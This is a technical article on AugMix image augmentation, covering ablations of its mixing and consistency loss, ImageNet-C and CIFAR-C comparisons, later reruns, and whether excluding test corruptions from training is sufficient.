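| The consistency loss stays high and the network learns slowly | The batch may be in the wrong order, so that the loss compares different photographs. Check that all clean images come first. |
| Either loss becomes undefined | A probability has become zero before the logarithm. Set a minimum for the mean prediction and compute the loss with 32-bit numbers. |
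| Turning on the consistency loss does not change the results | Gradients may not reach the predictions. Run the gradient test from the previous section. |
| The program runs out of memory when the loss is on | The network now receives three times as many images. Use a third of the batch size and lower the learning rate to match. |
| The GPU is often idle | The CPU can't prepare images fast enough. Add data-loading processes or reduce the width. |
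| Accuracy is good in training mode but poor in test mode | The running averages in batch normalisation do not suit the clean images. Send all three versions through the network together. |
| Clean error is higher than in ordinary training | The severity may be too high, the run too short or the network too small. Also check that the program does not augment the test images. |
| Error falls mainly on the brightness and contrast corruptions | The list of operations probably includes brightness or contrast. |

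## Which component does the work: the ablations

AugMix combines random operations, blending and a consistency loss. Its overall score does not measure how much each part contributes, so researchers run ablations, in which they remove one part, retrain the network and compare the errors.

### The test on CIFAR

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet 40-2 in five ways and measured its error on corrupted images, in per cent:

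| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard crops and flips | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain and the consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixing without the loss | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixing and the loss (full AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

The network with one random chain uses Random AutoAugment*, which alters each image without blending anything. Mixing without the loss is AugmentAndMix.

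The table's row for mixing leaves out the consistency loss that the row above it includes, so the rows are not cumulative, even though the errors fall from each row to the next. Subtracting neighbouring rows would put the effect of mixing at only 1.6 points on CIFAR-10-C, less than half its actual size.

The four networks with random operations form a two-by-two design, with mixing on or off and the loss on or off. The design measures each effect twice, once with the other part and once without it. The reductions in error, in percentage points, are:

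| Effect | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing, without the loss | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Mixing, with the loss | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Loss, without mixing | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Loss, with mixing | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Mixing helps more than the loss on both datasets. It also takes less GPU time.

Mixing and the consistency loss reinforce each other on CIFAR-100-C but not on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C, using both gives a gain of 7.7 points, compared with 6.6 for the sum of their separate gains. On CIFAR-10-C, using both gives 5.8 points, compared with a sum of 6.2.

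Part of this disagreement comes from measuring the gains in percentage points rather than as a share of the errors. On CIFAR-10-C, mixing removes 23% of the errors without the consistency loss and 24% with it, so the two parts work almost independently when measured proportionally. On CIFAR-100-C, mixing removes 9% of the errors without the loss and 12% with it, so the two parts reinforce each other by this measure too.

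### Random variety is the largest step on CIFAR

Augmenting each training image with one random chain lowers the error by 9.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 9.7 on CIFAR-100-C compared with standard training. That is 63% and 56% of AugMix's total improvement, without mixing or the consistency loss.

Randomness seems to matter as well as the choice of operations. AutoAugment*, which uses a fixed set of searched policies, has errors of 23.9% and 49.6% on the same network, six to seven points higher than the random chain. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoAugment*, because removing the forbidden operations damaged many of its CIFAR policies.

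Making the images harder does not replace variety. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested this in *AugMax* with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. For every image, they drew five sets of severities and kept the one that gave the highest classification loss, while the choice of operations and the mixing weights stayed random. Error on corrupted images was 43.1%, compared with 37.3% for ordinary AugMix. Their method, AugMax, instead searches for the mixing weights that raise the loss most and uses additional normalisation layers. Its error was 36.0%.

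On ImageNet, random variety accounts for a smaller share of the improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues report an mCE of 80.6 for standard training, 76.1 for Random AutoAugment* and 68.4 for AugMix. Variety accounts for 4.5 of the 12.2 points, or 37%. The other 7.7 come from mixing and the loss together, though some may come from longer training, because they mention 180 epochs for AugMix but not for Random AutoAugment*. The components were tested separately only on CIFAR, so the ImageNet results don't show how much mixing and the loss each contribute.

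### What the mixing step includes

Turning mixing off removes both the blend of three chains and the blend with the clean image. In the run with one chain and no consistency loss, the network therefore trains on fully altered images, whereas AugmentAndMix gives the clean image half the weight on average. The gain from mixing could come from combining several chains, keeping the clean image visible, or making the alterations milder.

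The number of chains made little difference on ImageNet, which suggests that blending in the clean image may matter more. A direct test would apply a single chain at lower severity, or blend a single chain with the clean image, but the published CIFAR table includes neither.

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) found in *PRIME* that the strength of the operations alone can have a large effect. Their method has the same basic structure as AugMix but uses random filters, smooth distortions and random colour changes instead of AugMix's nine operations. They trained several ResNet-18 networks without the consistency loss, multiplying the strength of all operations by a different factor for each network. Accuracy on corrupted images peaked at about a fifth of the default strength on CIFAR-10, and at about the default on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. An ablation that tests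 mixing at only one strength could therefore overstate or understate its benefit.

Modas and colleagues also suggest that mixing helps by bringing augmented images closer to corrupted ones. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and made 100 augmented versions and 75 corrupted versions of each. For every corrupted image, they measured the distance to the most similar augmented version in the internal representation of a separately trained network. Mixing reduced the average distance for AugMix by 15% and the median by 27%.

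The paper's examples make this plausible. Blending a clean image with shifted and sheared copies produces something like defocus or motion blur, and on CIFAR-10 a blend with a solarized copy can resemble impulse noise. But the measurement covers only resemblance, so it doesn't establish how much of the lower error comes from that resemblance.

### How much the results vary between runs

Networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds end up with slightly different errors. Hendrycks and colleagues report one number per method and don't give the spread across seeds, so it has to be estimated from later replications.

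Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained AugMix three times on the same Wide ResNet 40-2, for 200 epochs instead of 100. The average errors were 11.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 35.4% on CIFAR-100-C, close to the original 11.2% and 35.9%. The standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.04 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 for variants with other normalisation layers, but three results can be that close by chance.

Erichson, Lim and colleagues (*NoisyMix*, 2024) trained AugMix with five seeds on a slightly different Wide ResNet. The best and worst runs differed by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10-C and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100-C, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly half a point.

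Suppose each entry in the two-by-two design has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5, and the runs are independent. The average effect of the loss, taken over the runs with and without mixing, then has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{4\sigma^2} = \sigma = 0.5$$

The averages are 2.1 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.4 on CIFAR-100-C, much larger than chance would produce. The averages for mixing, 3.7 and 4.4 points, are even less likely to be due to chance.

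The evidence for reinforcement is much weaker. It depends on a difference between two differences, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4\sigma^2} = 1.0$. The observed values are −0.4 on CIFAR-10-C and +1.1 on CIFAR-100-C, so random variation between runs could explain the whole disagreement between the datasets.

### The loss also brings extra computation

Random variation can't explain the benefit of the consistency loss, but extra computation might, because the loss triples the number of images the network processes in each step.

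Adding the consistency penalty also changes which image the classification loss uses, from the augmented image to the clean one. The ablation therefore compares two training procedures that differ in the penalty, the number of images per example and the image paired with the label.

Separating these effects requires runs that show the network the same three images:

| Run | Images per photograph | Labels on | Consistency loss |
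|---|---|---|---|
| AugmentAndMix | one augmented | the augmented image | no |
| Extra copies | one clean, two augmented | all three | no |
| Extra copies with consistency | one clean, two augmented | all three | yes |
| AugMix | one clean, two augmented | the clean image | yes |

The run with extra copies is the crucial control. It averages three ordinary cross-entropies:

$$-\frac{1}{3}\bigl(\log p_0(y) + \log p_1(y) + \log p_2(y)\bigr)$$

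If a run with labeled augmented images and no consistency loss matched AugMix, the consistency loss would be unnecessary. Adding the loss to this run would measure its effect. Then removing the labels from the augmented images would measure the effect of using labels only on the clean images.

Training AugmentAndMix for three times as many epochs is a simpler control but a less exact one, because it also triples the number of parameter updates. Longer training can help. When Modas and colleagues trained PRIME for one and a half times as many epochs, its error on corrupted ImageNet-100 images fell from 28.4% to 27.5%.

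### Studies that controlled for extra images

Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, ran the control with several labelled copies, though not with AugMix images. They used 16 copies of each photograph on CIFAR-100 and eight on ImageNet. To keep the compute per step constant, they reduced the number of different photographs in a batch. A CIFAR batch of 64 images, for example, contained 16 copies each of four photographs. They tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs separately for each number of copies.

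Their full loss for $K$ copies is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\log p_k(y) + \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k \ne j}\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,p_j)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy averaged over the copies, and the second is the average divergence between all pairs of predictions. The accuracies on clean test images, in per cent, were:

| Dataset and network | One copy | Many copies | Many copies and consistency |
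|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet 16-4 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet, NF-ResNet-101 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet, NFNet-F0 with RandAugment | 80.3 | 81.3 | 81.9 |

The first two networks trained with only random crops and flips. Extra copies of the images added 0.9 to 1.1 points, and training for consistency added another 0.6 to 0.9. If AugMix behaved the same way, roughly half the apparent benefit of its loss would come from the extra images. The CIFAR-100 results are averages of five runs, while each ImageNet result comes from a single run.

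The two gains seem to have different causes. Adding copies of a photograph hardly changed how much the predictions for those copies differed, so Botev and colleagues attribute that gain to less random variation in the training steps. The penalty did bring the predictions closer together.

Botev and colleagues found further evidence that agreement matters. They also trained networks by averaging the logits of all copies and comparing only the average with the label, which lets a few confident copies compensate for wrong predictions on the others. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 64.3% with 16 copies. Adding the consistency penalty raised it to 75.9%, as high as with the ordinary loss.

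In these experiments, Botev and colleagues measured accuracy only on clean images and used a weaker penalty than AugMix. When three predictions are similar, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a third of the average KL divergence between pairs. AugMix's multiplier of 12 is therefore equivalent to a multiplier of about 4 in Botev and colleagues' setup, where they used 1.

Botev and colleagues cite similar findings by Yang and colleagues, who showed that training with a consistency penalty can generalise better than plain training on augmented images. But a 2020 study of penalties by Wang, Huang and colleagues cites earlier work by Jeong and colleagues in which such regularisation may have made results worse.

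For corrupted images, *AugMax* contains a partial control that its authors did not present as one. Its training step uses a clean image, an AugMix image and an image with adversarially chosen mixing weights. The label applies to the clean and the adversarial image, and the consistency loss compares all three. Wang, Xiao and colleagues varied only lambda, which leaves the number of images and the amount of computation per step unchanged. The errors for the Wide ResNet 40-2 were:

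| Lambda | 1 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C error | 11.1% | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| Clean error | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.1% |

In AugMax, raising lambda from 1 to 10 lowered the error on corrupted images by 1.8 points, almost the same as the 1.9-point reduction from adding the consistency loss to mixing in the original ablation. Every run used the same number of images, so extra images can't explain the difference. This result is good evidence that consistency itself improves robustness, although AugMax differs from AugMix in other ways and no run used a lambda of zero. However, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 did better with a lambda of 1.

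### Later results with and without the loss

*NoisyMix* contains a direct test of the loss with AugMix images. The method trains on these images, mixes the internal features of different photographs, and adds noise. Erichson and colleagues removed the parts in various combinations. *PRIME* provides a similar comparison with different operations. The table gives error rates in per cent, and the first three rows come from the original ablation and the independent reproduction on CIFAR-100:

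| Source and training images | Corrupted test set | Error without the loss | Error with the loss | Change in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AugMix | CIFAR-10-C | 13.1 | 11.2 | not given |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AugMix | CIFAR-100-C | 39.8 | 35.9 | not given |
| Reproduction, AugMix | CIFAR-100-C | 39.7 | 36.0 | not given |
| Erichson and colleagues, AugMix | CIFAR-100-C | 36.0 | 33.1 | −1.4 |
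| Erichson and colleagues, AugMix with feature mixing and noise | CIFAR-100-C | 31.4 | 28.1 | −0.9 |
| Modas and colleagues, PRIME | ImageNet-100-C | 31.2 | 28.4 | +1.2 |

The loss lowered the error on corrupted images in every case, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. Because the improvement held across networks and operations, it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but none of these comparisons separates the effect of the loss from that of the additional images.

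AugMix images account for most of the improvement in *NoisyMix* too. On their own, they lowered the error on CIFAR-100-C by 16.6 points, from 52.6% to 36.0%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it by another 2.9 points. Feature mixing and noise without the loss reached an error of 31.4%, lower than AugMix with the loss. However, that result does not follow the ImageNet-C exclusion rule, because the training noise overlaps with the test corruptions.

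The consistency loss improved clean accuracy in *NoisyMix* but reduced it in *PRIME*, where the operations distort images more strongly. Accuracy may have fallen in *PRIME* because forcing equal predictions across very different versions of an image keeps the network from using some useful detail.

PRIME's loss helped most on blur, where the error fell by 6.2 points, compared with 1.4 for noise, 1.0 for weather and 1.9 for digital corruptions. Blur accounted for about three fifths of the total gain. AugMix may not show the same pattern, since its mixed images already resemble several kinds of blur.

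The choice of operations can matter more than the consistency loss. On corrupted ImageNet-100 images, PRIME without the loss had an error of 31.2%, while AugMix with the loss had 39.3%.

### Puzzle Mix as a replacement for the loss

*Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) replaced the consistency loss with another way of combining images. It estimates which regions of two different photographs matter most to the network's prediction, then blends the photographs so that the important regions of both stay visible, and mixes the labels in proportion.

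Kim and colleagues applied this procedure to pairs of AugMix images and trained a Wide ResNet 28-10 on CIFAR-100. Finding the important regions takes one additional pass through the network per step, compared with the two additional passes that the consistency loss needs. The errors were:

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.1% | 49.1% | 27.9 |
| AugMix with the loss | 20.5% | 32.2% | 11.8 |
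| Puzzle Mix | 16.0% | 42.5% | 26.5 |
| Puzzle Mix on AugMix images, no loss | 16.5% | 29.9% | 13.4 |

Puzzle Mix applied to AugMix images had lower errors on both test sets than AugMix with the consistency loss, and it used less computation. Replacing the consistency loss with Puzzle Mix is therefore better for minimizing error on this benchmark.

The loss may still help. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on corrupted images when AugMix used the loss and by 13.4 points when Puzzle Mix replaced it. The Puzzle Mix version had lower error on corrupted images because its clean accuracy was much better. The comparison has no run with AugMix images but neither the loss nor Puzzle Mix, so how much each contributed on this network is unknown. Kim and colleagues averaged over 19 corruptions, including the four that the benchmark provides for tuning, so their errors are not directly comparable with averages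 over the usual 15.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding ordinary Mixup to AugMix raised the error on CIFAR-10-C. *Puzzle Mix* and *NoisyMix* both reported lower errors when they combined AugMix images with other ways of mixing photographs. Mixing different photographs is therefore not harmful in itself, and the method seems to matter. In *NoisyMix*, feature mixing lowered the error on CIFAR-100-C from 33.1% to 30.7%, even with the consistency loss and no added noise.

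### Clean accuracy on ImageNet

The missing loss is probably only one reason MosaicML gained just 0.5 points of clean accuracy, against 1.5 in the original paper. MosaicML also used a different training recipe and the set of 13 operations, which includes colour and contrast.

Kim and colleagues' 100-epoch version of AugMix lowered the clean error of ResNet-50 from 24.3% to 23.3% (1.1 points before rounding). The gain from AugMix can thus differ by several tenths of a point between training recipes. Measuring the contribution of the loss on ImageNet would require runs with the same operations, schedule and number of images, scored on both clean and corrupted photographs.

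## Results on ImageNet-C and how to compare them

AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4, on the scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Many later papers give 76.7 for the standard network and 65.3 for AugMix. Both pairs are correct, but they come from different code, so a gain calculated from one number from each pair is wrong.

### The original comparison

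Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix with ordinary training and five other methods, all on ResNet-50:

| Method | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard crops and flips | 23.9% | 80.6 |
| Random AutoAugment* | 23.6% | 76.1 |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5% | 74.3 |
| MaxBlur pooling | 23.0% | 73.4 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2% | 73.3 |
| AutoAugment* | 22.8% | 72.7 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4 |
| AugMix with Stylized ImageNet | 25.2% | 64.9 |

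MaxBlur pooling changes the network instead of the images, smoothing feature maps where the network reduces their resolution. Stylized ImageNet adds copies of the training photographs repainted in other styles.

AugMix had the lowest clean error in the table and the lowest mCE of any single method. Adding Stylized ImageNet lowered the mCE by another 3.5 points but raised clean error above that of ordinary training. The mCE for this combination is 64.9 in the paper's table but 64.1 in its text. The text is wrong, because the 15 corruption errors in the table average 64.9.

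Multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's error rate converts the scores to ordinary error rates. The standard network misclassified about 64% of the corrupted images and the AugMix network about 54%. Error on clean images fell by only 1.5 points, so most of the 10-point gain comes from robustness rather than general accuracy.

### Two scores for the same standard network

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) lists a standard ResNet-50 at 76.7 and AugMix at 65.3. The AugMix score matches that of the trained ResNet-50 the AugMix team released for download. The 76.7 baseline comes from the benchmark's first results in 2019.

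The standard networks behind the two baselines have the same clean error, 23.9%, so the difference between them doesn't show up in clean accuracy. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues say only that a ResNet-50 trained with a different codebase scored 80.6. The two networks do about equally well on noise, but the one that scored 76.7 does eight or nine points better on snow, fog, brightness and contrast. Training code can differ in many small ways, such as how it resizes images or varies their colours, and nobody has published which of these caused the gap.

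The four possible subtractions give very different gains:

| | AugMix at 68.4 | AugMix at 65.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network at 80.6 | 12.2 | 15.3 |
| Standard network at 76.7 | 8.3 | 11.4 |

Scores should be subtracted only if they come from the same codebase. Of the differences here, only 12.2 and 11.4 meet that condition, and each is about 15% of its baseline. The quickest way to check whether scores from different papers are comparable is to look up what each paper reports for a standard ResNet-50.

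The same rule applies to comparisons with larger networks. In the codebase where ResNet-50 scores 80.6, a 152-layer ResNet scores 74.0 and a 500-layer one scores 68.5. The identical baseline suggests that the original AugMix experiments used this code. If so, AugMix improved a 50-layer network's robustness as much as making it ten times deeper would have. On the other scale, the 152-layer network scores 69.3, and a ResNet-50 first trained on a collection ten times the size of ImageNet scores 65.8, which AugMix slightly betters without additional photographs.

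### Gains by corruption

The next table gives the corruption errors from the original paper and the gain from AugMix on both scales. The column for Random AutoAugment* shows the effect of random operations alone.

| Corruption | Standard | Random AutoAugment* | AugMix | Gain, original | Gain, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 70 | 65 | 14 | 13 |
| Shot noise | 80 | 71 | 66 | 14 | 16 |
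| Impulse noise | 82 | 72 | 67 | 15 | 15 |
| Defocus blur | 82 | 80 | 70 | 12 | 11 |
| Glass blur | 90 | 86 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Motion blur | 84 | 82 | 66 | 18 | 19 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 81 | 66 | 14 | 16 |
| Snow | 86 | 81 | 75 | 11 | 9 |
| Frost | 81 | 77 | 72 | 9 | 7 |
| Fog | 75 | 72 | 67 | 8 | 1 |
| Brightness | 65 | 61 | 58 | 7 | 3 |
| Contrast | 79 | 75 | 58 | 21 | 14 |
| Elastic | 91 | 88 | 79 | 12 | 11 |
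| Pixelate | 77 | 73 | 69 | 8 | 17 |
| JPEG | 80 | 72 | 69 | 11 | 11 |

In the original results, AugMix helps most with contrast and motion blur, followed by zoom blur and the three kinds of noise. The large gains on motion blur, zoom blur and noise and the small gains on fog and brightness appear on both scales. The results for contrast and pixelate depend much more on the code. A third of the contrast gain disappears in the second comparison, so any explanation of why AugMix helps with contrast in particular requires caution.

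The middle columns help show where each gain comes from. Random operations alone account for about two thirds of the improvement on noise. On motion blur they account for only 2 of the 18 points, and on zoom blur they make the network slightly worse. Most of the gain on these two blurs must come from blending, the consistency loss or AugMix's longer training. Blending is the most likely cause, because blended images look much like blurred ones. Blended images also look washed out, which may explain why contrast improves by 21 points with AugMix but by 4 with Random AutoAugment*.

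Brightness has less room for improvement than the other corruptions. AugMix lowers the ordinary error rate from about 37% to 33% on altered brightness, and from about 67% to 49% on altered contrast. AutoAugment* has lower normalized errors than AugMix on pixelate (57), fog (64) and brightness (56).

An experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests another reason for the pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues added wave patterns to the test images, one frequency at a time, and recorded the error for each. A standard Wide ResNet had low error on broad waves, but its error exceeded 80% on fine ones. The AugMix network did as well on broad waves and far better on medium and fine ones. This fits the large gains on noise, which disturbs fine detail, and the small gains on fog and brightness.

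### Results on CIFAR

On the smaller CIFAR images, AugMix was further ahead of its competitors. These are average error rates in per cent over the four networks that Hendrycks and colleagues trained:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 29.0 | 55.6 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 | 56.1 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 52.6 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 |
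| AutoAugment* | 5.0 | 26.0 | 52.5 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 27.2 | 55.2 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 38.3 |

CutMix pastes a patch of one photograph into another. Like Cutout, it lowered clean error without making the networks more robust on CIFAR-10-C. Corruption raised the standard networks' error by 23.6 points and the AugMix networks' error by 7.4 points, so nearly all of AugMix's advantage is robustness.

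The gain holds across different networks. On CIFAR-10-C, the AugMix error ranged from 10.9% for ResNeXt to 15.0% for the All Convolutional Network, while every competing result was above 22%. AugMix also lowered the error for every corruption at every severity.

The paper's introduction gives slightly different averages from the table, with error falling from 28.4% to 12.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 54.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100-C. The table's averages are the ones to cite because they match the mean of its four networks. The introduction also says that both errors were roughly halved, which is fair for CIFAR-10-C, where error fell by 57%, but not for CIFAR-100-C, where it fell by only 31%.

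### Steadier predictions and calibration

A network with a reasonable error rate can still call an object a dog in one video frame and a cat in the next. ImageNet-P uses videos to measure this with the flip probability, the share of neighbouring frame pairs that receive different predictions. If a video has 31 frames and the prediction changes three times, the flip probability is 3 out of 30, or 10%. Noise doesn't change gradually from frame to frame, so for noise videos the metric compares each frame with the first one.

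As with mCE, the benchmark divides by AlexNet's result and averages over the ten kinds of change:

$$\mathrm{mFR} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{p=1}^{10}\frac{\mathrm{FP}_p}{\mathrm{FP}_p^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{FP}_p$ is the flip probability for change $p$, and mFR is the mean flip rate. AugMix lowered the mFR from 57.2% to 37.4%. This is a drop of 19.8 percentage points, or about 35% of the original rate, though the paper calls it an improvement of approximately 20%. The next best single method, Patch Uniform, reached 45.3%.

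Without rotation and translation, the two changes that AugMix uses in training, the rate still falls by 20 points, from 59.5% to 39.5%, so these two did not inflate the average. The largest improvements were on motion blur (62% to 30%) and snow (66% to 38%). Combining AugMix with Stylized ImageNet gave 38.9%, slightly worse than AugMix alone, even though the combination had the better mCE.

The flip rate needs to be read together with accuracy, because a network that always gives the same wrong answer never flips. In a later comparison by Erichson and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a lower flip rate than AugMix (33.3% vs. 37.6%) but also lower accuracy on clean images (63.9% vs. 77.5%).

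AugMix also improved calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10-C, the typical gap between the two fell from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points, averaged over the four networks. On ImageNet-C, the network trained with AugMix was also much better calibrated than the standard network.

### Reruns from 2025 and 2026

Recent reruns confirm AugMix's gains on CIFAR but show much smaller ones on ImageNet. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025), AugMix lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.5% to 15.2% and on CIFAR-100-C from 59.1% to 42.6%. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar reductions with a different Wide ResNet, from 28.5% to 13.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 51.9% to 37.0% on CIFAR-100-C.

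On ImageNet, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, trained ResNet-50 with one technique at a time under the same settings:

| Technique | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 76.7 |
| CutMix | 76.9% | 76.9 |
| RandAugment | 76.5% | 73.7 |
| AutoAugment | 76.4% | 73.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7% | 70.3 |

AugMix gained 3.9 points here, about a third of the gain in the 2021 comparison. But Yang, Shi and colleagues did not test the full method. They used PyTorch's AugMix module, which builds the images without the consistency loss, and trained for 90 epochs instead of 180. No run separates the effects of these two differences. The result is a fair estimate of the gain from adding the PyTorch module to a standard training program, though TrivialAugment would have done better.

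TrivialAugment applies one random operation to each image, drawn from AutoAugment's full set. That set includes brightness and contrast, so TrivialAugment's score does not measure robustness to entirely unseen corruptions. The same is true of the unrestricted AutoAugment and RandAugment in this table, and of PyTorch's AugMix unless the user turns off the extra operations.

Yoo and Yoon found no benefit on ImageNet. AugMix changed clean accuracy from 69.48% to 69.33% and the average error on corrupted images from 69.37% to 69.34%. The corruption figures are plain error rates, so they are not comparable with mCE. The 0.15-point drop in clean accuracy means little in a single run. The lack of a robustness gain is harder to dismiss, because DeepAugment, which distorts photographs with altered image-processing networks, lowered the error on corrupted images to 56.7% under the same conditions.

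The most likely explanation is the training setup. Yoo and Yoon used ResNet-18, a much smaller network than ResNet-50, and trained it for only 50 epochs. MosaicML had warned that AugMix may not be worth using with small networks and short runs.

Yoo and Yoon offer a theory of which augmentations work. If some augmented images lie very close to the originals, training should find parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss, which should make the network more robust. This fits their CIFAR results but does not explain the ImageNet results. There, AugMix and DeepAugment produced almost the same share of images within the same distance of the originals (1.1%), but AugMix reduced the error by 0.03 points and DeepAugment by 12.7.

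### NoisyMix

Erichson and colleagues compared NoisyMix, their extension of AugMix with feature mixing and noise, with AugMix itself on ImageNet. The results for ResNet-50, as accuracies in per cent except for the flip rate, were:

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.5 | 37.6 |
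| NoisyMix | 77.6 | 52.3 | 52.4 | 28.5 |

The AugMix row is evidently the released model, since an mCE of 65.3 corresponds to an accuracy of 48.3%. NoisyMix leads it by 4.0 points on the full benchmark. Leaving out the three noise corruptions reduces the lead to 1.9 points. This comparison is fairer because NoisyMix trains on noise, which the benchmark's rules exclude. NoisyMix's flip rate also remains well below AugMix's without the noise tests (29.7% against 37.2%), so those tests don't explain the difference.

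Erichson and colleagues also tested whether robustness persists after fine-tuning, by training ImageNet networks further on CIFAR and testing them on corrupted CIFAR images. Pretraining with AugMix instead of standard training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.1% to 79.9%, while clean accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose by 1.7 points, less than the 2.2-point gain on clean images. Little of AugMix's robustness carried over, so a network that has to handle corrupted images probably needs AugMix during fine-tuning too.

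### Where AugMix stands now

On CIFAR, AugMix alone is no longer competitive with the best methods, but its parts remained in use for a long time. In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues described NoisyMix as the top method for both CIFAR corruption benchmarks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. They surpassed it with a method that uses no AugMix images. Their method trains on real and AI-generated photographs, repaints some of each in the styles of paintings, and adds TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise. After 600 epochs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 93.5%, compared with 92.8% for NoisyMix both on the leaderboard and in a rerun. On CIFAR-100-C, its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.8% for NoisyMix in a rerun.

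Siedel and colleagues also added the Jensen-Shannon consistency loss to their method. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C but fell by 0.8 on CIFAR-100-C and by 2.9 on a corrupted version of TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes. The loss therefore does not help every strong augmentation.

On ImageNet-C, combinations that include AugMix still compare well with newer training recipes. Both sources for the following mCE scores report 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50, so the scores are roughly comparable:

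| Network | Training | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | AugMix images, 90 epochs | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix images with Suppress and Diversify | 68.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Modern recipe, 600 epochs | 66.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Full AugMix, released model | 65.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Modern recipe with Suppress and Diversify | 61.5 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 |
| ConvNeXt-base | Modern recipe with Suppress and Diversify | 50.7 |
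| ResNeXt-101 | DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 |

The modern recipe combines TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix, random erasing and other techniques. A ResNet-50 trained with it reaches 80.7% clean accuracy, about three points above the released AugMix model, but is slightly less robust.

Suppress and Diversify modifies the network's first layer early in training. It keeps the filters whose outputs change least when an image is damaged, and replaces the others with flipped and shuffled copies of the ones it kept. To find the stable filters, Yang, Shi and colleagues used images with altered contrast and added noise. Both resemble test corruptions, so part of the gain may come from that overlap. Across eight random seeds on ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, so differences of a point or two in the table may not be meaningful.

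In 2021, a ResNeXt-101 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix scored 44.5, better than the best model in the 2026 study, the newer and similarly sized ConvNeXt-base. AugMix contributes to such combinations, since adding it to DeepAugment improved ResNet-50's score from 60.4 to 53.6.

Much larger networks, such as DINOv3 (which scores 19.6), now do far better than all of these results. AugMix is now mostly useful for networks of ordinary size trained on a limited number of images.

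## Whether excluding the named corruptions is enough

AugMix leaves out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, but its images can still resemble corrupted ones. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this resemblance partly explains the success of AugMix and similar methods on ImageNet-C. If so, some of the gain may disappear on different kinds of corruption.

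### The motion-blur experiment

Overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a photograph produces an image much like motion blur, which smears an object along the path of the camera. To see whether networks benefit from this similarity, Mintun and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10, each with a single type of operation, overlaying images made with random versions of that operation, as AugMix does. They then tested the networks on images with motion blur.

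On blurred images, the networks trained with translate, shear or rotate made clearly fewer errors than one trained on clean images. Posterize, equalize and solarize brought no gain. The exclusion rule permits all six operations, but only the first three produce overlaid copies that look like blur.

Solarize resembles impulse noise in that it can insert bright pixels into an image, although it picks them by value rather than at random.

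### Minimal sample distance

Comparing pixels is a poor way to measure such resemblance, because two patterns of noise can differ at every pixel and still look alike. Mintun and colleagues instead compare how two alterations change a network's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer. Their measure, the minimal sample distance, works as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network with ordinary crops and flips only, so that its features do not depend on the operations under study.
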